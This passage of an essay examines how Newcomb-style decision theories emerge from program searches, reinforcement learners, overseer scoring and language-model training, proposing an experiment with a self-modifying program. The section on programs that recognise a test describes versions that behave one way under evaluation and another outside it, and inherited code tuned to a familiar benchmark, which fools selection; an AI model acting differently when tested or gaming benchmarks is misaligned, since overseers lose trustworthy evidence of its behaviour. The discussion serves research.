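For an engineer, the second row may not matter, because both sides would ship the same program. The third row does matter, and it limits what one can learn by asking which agent an engineer would build, because the answer depends on the decision theory the engineer already uses. Suppose a predictor has already forecast which program a team will write. An engineer who uses causal decision theory will treat the forecast as fixed and write a two-boxer, while one who uses functional decision theory will write a one-boxer if the forecast came from a model of the team's reasoning.

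Neal mentions a proposal by Wolfgang Spohn that might bring the two sides closer. Spohn treats the choice as already made when the predictor acts, because later thought only reveals a view that the person held all along. Neal objects that people can reconsider and reach a different conclusion. This objection is weaker for a deterministic program with a known input, because the predictor can run the whole computation in advance, including any reconsidering. But a causal theorist can still say that nothing the program does after the prediction changes what is in the box.

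### No program does best in every problem

No decision theory can deserve to recommend itself in every possible situation, although one that did recommend itself in all of them would be hard to criticise. The anti-Newcomb problem shows why. It uses the same boxes as Newcomb's problem, but the predictor ignores the player and instead runs a program that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) in the player's place. The predictor fills the opaque box if that program takes only that box.

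The simulated UDT program takes one box, so the opaque box is full. A CDT player takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. A UDT player takes only one and gets $1,000,000, because the predictor is running its code. If it took both, the simulation would too, and the opaque box would be empty.

A UDT agent would turn itself into a two-boxer if it had an earlier chance to rewrite itself and the predictor left that chance out of the simulation. Only a real rewrite would make the agent's code differ from the simulation's, so the agent would gain nothing by pretending to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues' proof that UDT agents keep their decision rule therefore doesn't apply here.

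Replacing UDT with a better theory won't solve the problem, because the predictor can simulate that theory instead. Let X be whatever program it simulates:

| What X does | What X earns as a player | What another program earns by taking both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |

X can make sure that no rival beats it only by taking both boxes, which means giving up $999,000. X should take one box if success means earning as much as possible, but both if success means earning at least as much as any rival would.

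Randomness helps only a little. Suppose a predictor runs X and pays $100 to any player who presses a different button from the one X pressed. If X always presses the same button, it earns nothing, while a program that presses the other one earns $100. If X chooses at random each time, every player averages $50. But a predictor could work out X's probabilities and pay only players whose probabilities are different, and X would again earn nothing.

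Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory wins everywhere. They claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how it behaves in the problem at hand. The anti-Newcomb problem is unfair only to players running X, but it seems to meet this definition because every player who takes both boxes finds the same contents as long as X's choice stays the same.

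One remedy they discuss is to give each theory its own version of the problem. An FDT agent and a CDT agent would each have to act differently from a copy of itself, and both would lose. They don't know how to find the matching version of a problem in general, or whether one always exists.

Schwarz thinks the definition assumes what it is supposed to prove. A causal decision theorist can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome depends partly on a box whose contents the agent can't affect. An evidential theorist can take "depends" to mean evidential dependence, and by that standard EDT will often do better than FDT. MacAskill adds that each theory calculates expected utility in its own way, so each can claim to maximize it.

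### What would change each side's mind

Yudkowsky and Soares say they know of no intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival, so a clear example should change their minds. Schwarz offers a possible example in which a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but has reason to think that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. FDT therefore tells him to have children.

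In this case FDT doesn't even seem to be the best theory for the son to have. Someone who could design the son's character, but not the father's, would make him decline to have a child, because the father isn't predicting the son. A functional decision theorist could answer that the problem is unfair, since the son's fate depends on what someone else did. But the other player in a twin Prisoner's Dilemma is someone else too, and Yudkowsky and Soares count that case in FDT's favour. A version in a search tree would be in the son's position if its parent had run the same code and creating a child made it worse off.

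Schwarz would want a definition of fairness that doesn't already favour FDT. He would also welcome a proof that derives FDT's rule from simple constraints on preferences, like the proofs that exist for standard theories, but he doesn't consider it essential.

MacAskill asks for an account of when two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that prints a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The two machines run the same algorithm only if the sign means "positive" in that country, and nothing inside the machines determines what it means. If the same applies to a predictor and an agent, it is unclear what FDT recommends to the agent. He also thinks FDT's recommendation would change abruptly at some point in a series of cases where a mere cause of one-boxing gradually becomes more like a predictor. A good theory of computation might answer these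 objections, but he would not accept FDT unless he also gave up Guaranteed Payoffs.

Neal can recommend one box against a nearly perfect predictor only because he thinks such a predictor would have to simulate the chooser. A predictor that was almost always right without simulating anyone would refute that assumption, and Neal would then have to recommend two boxes even though nearly everyone who took them left with $1,000. An experiment that showed only that one-boxing programs ended up richer would settle much less, because Lewis and his critics both expected that result.

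## What selection by results produces, in theory and in tests

A search procedure that keeps whatever scored well doesn't need a decision theory. It runs each version of a program, scores the results and builds on the versions that did well. Causal and functional decision theorists disagree about whether one-boxers are rational, but the search counts only what they win. An observer could still describe how the selected versions behave towards a predictor or a copy as following one decision theory or another, and which theory the behaviour resembles depends on what the tests contain.

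### What the tests reward

Suppose the tests include Newcomb's problem, and a perfect predictor examines each version just before the search tests it. One-boxing versions win $1,000,000 and two-boxing versions win $1,000, so the search keeps the one-boxers, whatever their reasons. A version hard-coded to take one box does as well as a version that reasons using functional decision theory (FDT).

Suppose the predictor examined only the root, forecast which version the search would return, and set the contents of the box for the whole search. Every version then finds the same contents, so two-boxers win $1,000 more than one-boxers and the search returns a two-boxer. The predictor foresaw this and left the box empty. A root that followed causal decision theory (CDT) and chose its successor deliberately would have got the same result.

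| What the tests contain | Which versions score higher | Theory that the survivors resemble |
|---|---|---|
| A predictor that examines each version | One-boxers, by $999,000 | EDT, UDT or FDT |
| A predictor that examined only the root | Two-boxers, by $1,000 | CDT |
| No predictors or copies | Neither | Whatever the root or its language model already resembled |

Selection responds only to differences between competing versions. A prediction made before the search began is the same for all of them, so it can't affect which one wins. If a larger process ran many searches from different roots and kept the most profitable, the prediction would differ between searches, and the process would favour those that return one-boxers.

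Selection can also favour what updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends. In counterfactual mugging, the prize is a hundred times the payment, so a version that pays falls behind one that refuses over ten tests only if all ten tosses land heads, which happens about one time in a thousand. The search will therefore nearly always keep the version that pays, although every payment looks like a waste when the version makes it.

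Accidental correlations can mislead a search for a while. For example, the predictor might fill the box for any version whose code includes a certain editing tool, and the first version to acquire the tool might happen to be a one-boxer. Its descendants inherit both traits, so one-boxers outscore two-boxers, much as non-smokers outlive smokers in the smoking lesion problem. The search favours one-boxing until some descendant keeps the tool but takes both boxes, winning $1,000 more than its one-boxing relatives.

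All of this assumes that the search runs enough tests to detect the differences. If 5% of the tasks are Newcomb-style, and one-boxers pass 90% of those while two-boxers pass 10%, their overall scores differ by only 4 percentage points. After 15 tests, the measured score of a version with a true success rate of 50% has a standard error of about 13 points. The search would have to pool results from many related versions before it could reliably favour the one-boxers.

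### Learning from past rewards

A single agent can also select by results, by repeating the acts that have brought high rewards. Oesterheld's *Doing what has worked well in the past* (2018) shows that such an agent ends up following evidential decision theory (EDT) in a series of similar Newcomb-style problems. He calls the proof trivial. The average reward that has followed an act estimates the expected reward given that act, which is what EDT maximises.

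The agent's record contains results only for the acts it performed. When it took one box, it can't look up what it would have won that day by taking both, so it never uses the dominance argument for two-boxing in its calculation.

This result requires the contents of the box to correlate with the agent's actual choice. But programs often choose partly at random, and a predictor that reads the code may learn only the probabilities. In that case, learning from past rewards can have the opposite effect.

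### Learning the value of each act

Bell and colleagues studied a common kind of reinforcement learner, which estimates the value of each act in each state and revises the estimate after each reward. It usually takes the act with the highest estimate but sometimes tries others. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows only the agent's probability of taking one box, and two-boxing always pays 5 more than one-boxing. The agent's estimates come to reflect this and it takes both boxes more often, so the predictor fills the opaque box less often. The average reward of an agent that began by nearly always taking one box would fall from about 10 to about 5, even though each change in its behaviour looked like an improvement by its estimates.

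Bell and colleagues prove a general theorem about such agents, which makes two assumptions. The agent must eventually take almost only acts with the highest estimates, and its estimates must become accurate if its policy settles down. Any policy π that it settles on must then be *strongly ratifiable*:

- π(a | s) > 0 only if q(a | s, π) is the highest value available in state s

Here q(a | s, π) is the expected future reward from taking act a in state s while the agent's policy is π. Every act the policy ever selects must therefore be a best act for an agent with that policy, which is CDT's test for a ratifiable policy. In Newcomb's problem, only the policy of always two-boxing passes. The theorem covers Q-learning and SARSA, two standard learning rules, if the agent never stops exploring, its learning rates are suitable, and small changes in its policy have only small effects on the environment.

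An agent that explores only a limited number of times has to meet a weaker condition, that all the acts it continues to take have equal value. Any policy that always takes the same act meets this condition, so an agent that happened to stop exploring while one-boxing could continue to one-box. But some optimal policies fail even this condition. Suppose act A pays 1 − 100(p − ½)² and act B pays 1 less, where p is the probability of A. The best policy takes A 50.5% of the time, but a learner can't stay there because A always pays more than B.

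### When learning never settles

A strongly ratifiable policy exists in every problem of this continuous kind, but the agent may never reach one. Bell and colleagues use a version of Death in Damascus in which surviving is worth 10 and Death goes to each city with the same probability as the agent. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city with equal odds, which earns 5 on average. An *epsilon-greedy* agent, which takes its favourite act except for rare experiments, never mixes its acts evenly and so never settles. Even if it spends half its days in each city, it earns close to nothing, because Death almost always goes to the city it favours that day.

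A *softmax* agent does better because its action probabilities change smoothly with its estimates. Bell and colleagues tested one in a variant where meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. The best policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, and the agent reliably learned this policy if it reduced its randomness slowly enough. They also constructed a three-action problem in which a softmax agent can't settle, because its learning pushes it away from the only ratifiable policy when it gets close.

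A variant of rock-paper-scissors seems to have the same effect with a less contrived design. The opponent chooses each move with the same probabilities as the agent, and the agent gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. Always playing rock guarantees a draw, but the agent then learns that paper would win and switches to paper, and the opponent switches too. In experiments, epsilon-greedy agents cycled through the three moves, and the cycles grew longer. Bell and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that neither kind of agent ever settles in this game. The only ratifiable policy, an even mixture of the three moves, averages −3, much worse than the 0 from always playing rock.

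A search that tests fixed programs compares whole policies, so it isn't limited to ratifiable ones. In Newcomb's problem with rewards of 10 and 5, a program's average reward rises with p, so the search moves towards p = 1, while the learner moves towards p = 0.

| Problem | Agent that learns the value of each act | Search among fixed programs |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Takes both boxes, worth 5 | Takes one box, worth 10 |
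| Death in Damascus | An even mixture, worth 5, if it settles | An even mixture, worth 5 |
| Rock-paper-scissors with costly losses | Appears never to settle | Always the same move, worth 0 |

The two processes can also work against each other. A search might select a program that starts as a one-boxer and keeps learning after the search ends. If the tests were too short for much learning, developers would deploy a program that one-boxed in the tests and then gradually became a two-boxer.

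### An outer loop around short-sighted learners

Selection can also add foresight to a learner that has none. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had an agent play a Prisoner's Dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting raises the agent's immediate reward by 0.5 but lowers its reward at the next step by 1.

| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
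|---|---|---|
| Cooperated at the last step | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected at the last step | −1 | −0.5 |

The learner optimized only its immediate reward, so in theory it should defect, and it almost always did when trained alone. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, the loop replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts the learning rates. The reward and each learner's learning rule stayed the same, but with large populations and short intervals the agents often cooperated. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step and one that always defects gets −0.5, so the outer loop tends to copy cooperators.

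Cooperation appeared even when each interval lasted a single step, so the outer loop's longer horizon can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues think correlation also plays a part. An agent that is cooperating now probably also cooperated one step earlier, which raises its present reward. The outer loop thus favours cooperation for the same reason an EDT agent would, although nothing in the system reasons about evidence.

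The two explanations were also tested with other algorithms. An outer loop that maximised total reward over the interval produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step, which is consistent with the first explanation. Q-learning without an outer loop produced cooperation through correlation alone in 10 of 30 runs, with the agent cooperating most of the time in those runs. This evidence is weaker because the cooperation depended on an artificial starting point that included an invented memory of defecting. Without that starting point, the agent always learned to defect.

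The experiment shows that an outer process can preserve behaviour that a program's own learning rule would remove. A tree search is also an outer process, and it might preserve such behaviour in node agents that care only about their present task. The experiment doesn't show learners making sacrifices for their descendants, because the benefit of cooperating comes at the learner's own next step.

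Designers can weaken this effect by changing which learner receives the benefit. Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that each cooperator's reward went to the next learner to arrive. Cooperation fell almost to its original level in most settings, though it still occurred up to 20% of the time with ten learners and one-step intervals. The method failed in a simulated news service. Population-based training made a recommendation program there more accurate, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The copies of that environment became different from one another over time, so a learner faced different users each time it was moved.

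### Agents that compare whole policies

Later work builds the comparison of policies into the agent itself. The agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* lists possible policies, calculates each one's expected reward in the worst case it considers possible, and follows the best one. In a test on Newcomb's problem with prizes of 10 and 1, it took one box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, the threshold Neal's formula gives for these prizes. It also found the best policies in Death in Damascus and in a coordination game.

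In these tests, the experimenters told the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it learned nothing. The tests show that an agent with a correct description of Newcomb's problem can calculate the best policy. It would be harder for an agent to discover the predictor from its rewards.

A separate experiment measured how much an agent loses by planning for the worst. Agents chose repeatedly between two options, and in risky worlds the better-looking one occasionally carried a penalty of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky but an ordinary Bayesian agent believed that only 1% were, the Bayesian agent incurred the penalty in 65% of runs and the infra-Bayesian agent in 4%. When 99% of worlds were safe and the Bayesian agent knew it, the infra-Bayesian agent typically scored about 40 points below the best policy, while the Bayesian agent scored less than one point below it.

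### How an overseer assigns scores

Developers often use an overseer, either a person or another program, to score what an agent does. If the agent tries to get the highest score, the decision theory it appears to follow depends on whether the overseer can see the outcome (Oesterheld, 2019, *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*).

Suppose a predictor is right 90% of the time. If the overseer counts the money afterwards, the score simply reports the winnings, and the agent's own theory determines its choice. A CDT agent takes both boxes and an EDT agent takes one. If the overseer sees only the agent's act, it has to estimate the winnings, and its estimates determine the choice:

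| | Score for one box | Score for both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer that uses EDT | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| Overseer that uses CDT and thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty | $500,000 | $501,000 |

Any agent that wants a high score will take one box under the first overseer and both under the second, whatever its own theory. A causal decision theorist acting as overseer agrees that an agent seen taking one box has probably won the million, so her honest estimate is $900,000. But if she reports honest estimates, the agent will learn to take one box. To get it to take both, as she thinks is rational, she has to give scores that she believes are inaccurate.

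Oesterheld's proofs cover single decisions by agents that already understand their situation. He leaves open which theory real learning algorithms follow. Still, the same distinction applies to a tree search. If the search runs a version and counts the tests it passes, the score depends on the outcome, but if a language model grades the version's plan without running it, the way that model evaluates Newcomb's problem could affect which versions the search keeps.

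### What language models answer

The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) do not change the underlying language model, so the agent versions they produce will probably treat predictors and copies the way that model does, unless the tests select for something else.

The most systematic test of this is DTBench, which Oesterheld and colleagues introduced in 2024. Epoch AI describes it as a set of 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-style problems, most of them written by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 have correct answers and measure whether a model understands the problems. Random guessing scores 40%, and the benchmark's creators think a nearly perfect score is achievable. The other 130 ask for the model's own view, such as whether to take one box, so a model can show that it understands CDT without endorsing it.

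Informal tests suggest that most models favour one box. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* tested seven models that were current in early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. All seven said they would take one box and gave the thirder's answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem. As the title indicates, they also favoured smoking in the smoking lesion problem. FDT recommends this combination of one-boxing and smoking.

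These answers are weak evidence about how the models would act. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, a 2025 blog post by jacktlab about a similar test, warns that a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, and that a change of wording might change the answer. The answers are also not good evidence that training by results leads to one-boxing. When the post was discussed on LessWrong, a forum where many people favour one-boxing, a commenter noticed that some models called the predictor "Omega", the forum's usual name for it. The models may have picked up the forum's opinion along with its vocabulary.

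### Training copies against one another

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* (2026) tested whether training by results can change a model's opinion. The experimenters trained Kimi K2.6, an openly available model, on Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of itself. Each player got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator lost 1. For each prompt, the experimenters sampled 16 answers and scored each by its average result against the other 15. Training then made answers that scored above average more likely and the others less likely.

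If k of the 16 answers cooperate, the scores are:

- a cooperator: ((k − 1) − (16 − k)) / 15 = (2k − 17) / 15
- a defector: 2k / 15

In any mixed group, a defector therefore scores 17/15 (about 1.13) more than a cooperator. But a group averages 1 if everyone cooperates and 0 if everyone defects. The training compares answers only within a group, where all are scored against nearly the same opponents, so it rewards defection. If it had compared whole groups, it would have rewarded cooperation. Selection by results thus produced behaviour like that of a CDT agent, even though the players were copies.

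After 70 rounds of training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On DTBench's questions about attitudes, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 changed the other way. The model answered yes in 18 of 20 trials, up from none, when asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

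One commenter who generally prefers FDT thought it should probably recommend defection in this setting too. If so, learning to defect isn't by itself a sign of CDT. The changed answers to abstract questions are better evidence, because the training never rewarded those answers. But the experimenters designed the training to produce the effect efficiently. They expect the pressure towards CDT to be weaker and noisier in ordinary training with several agents, and think other training might easily override it.

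### Programs that recognise a test

Selection can act only on what a program does while the search is testing it. Suppose one version takes one box everywhere and another does so only when it recognises a test. If the second version recognises 95% of tests, the search must run 59 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it take both boxes at least once. If it recognises every test, the two versions will score equally well, and the search can't select between them by their results.

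A version can behave like this without planning any deception. It might have inherited code that behaves differently on a familiar benchmark, and the search would keep that code if it improved the score. A predictor that examines the version's code may detect the difference, but only if it considers what the version would do outside a test. A predictor that only runs the version under test conditions will make the same mistake as the search.

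### An experiment on a self-modifying program

The published scores of the Darwin Gödel Machine and HGM come from programming tasks. The bugs in these tasks don't depend on a prediction of what the agent will do, so the scores can't show whether such a search would produce one-boxers. Researchers could find out by adding a Newcomb-style task to HGM's tests.

HGM records only passes and failures, so the prizes would have to be chances of passing. A full opaque box could provide a 90% chance, and the transparent box could add 10 percentage points. Before each test, the predictor would run the same version once on the same task and fill the opaque box if the version took one box in that run. A version that takes one box with probability p would then pass with probability 0.1 + 0.8p, which is 90% for a consistent one-boxer and 10% for a consistent two-boxer. The two runs would need separate random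 numbers, and the version should keep no memory of the first run.

The experimenters could compare four searches:

1. The predictor runs the version that the search is about to test.
2. The predictor runs the root once, and the result determines the contents of the box for the whole search.
3. A coin toss determines the contents before each test.
4. The predictor works as in the first search, but the search picks parents at random and ignores their scores.

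Selection should favour one-boxing in the first search and two-boxing in the second and third. The fourth would help separate the effect of selection from that of the node agents' own planning, because the agents' scores would have no effect on which of them had children. If one-boxing spread there too, the agents would probably be writing one-boxers deliberately.

The root should not already be a firm one-boxer, because the first search would then have little to change. It could be built on a model such as GPT-5.4 mini, which defected at every level of similarity to the other player in Kundu and colleagues' experiments, or it could choose at random.

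The pressure towards two-boxing would be much weaker than the pressure towards one-boxing. In the first search, ten tests would usually be enough to tell a consistent one-boxer from a consistent two-boxer. In the third, the one-boxer would pass 45% of its tests and the two-boxer 55%, and each would need about 200 tests before the difference reached twice its standard error. If the third search failed to produce two-boxers, it would most likely be because it used too few tests.

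After each search, the experimenters should test the final version on new problems, such as a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, counterfactual mugging and the smoking lesion problem. Some of these should look like ordinary programming work. If the version takes one box only when it sees the familiar wording, it has learned the answer to one task. There would be much better evidence that selection by results can produce something like FDT if the version also cooperates with its copy, pays in counterfactual mugging and smokes in the smoking lesion problem.
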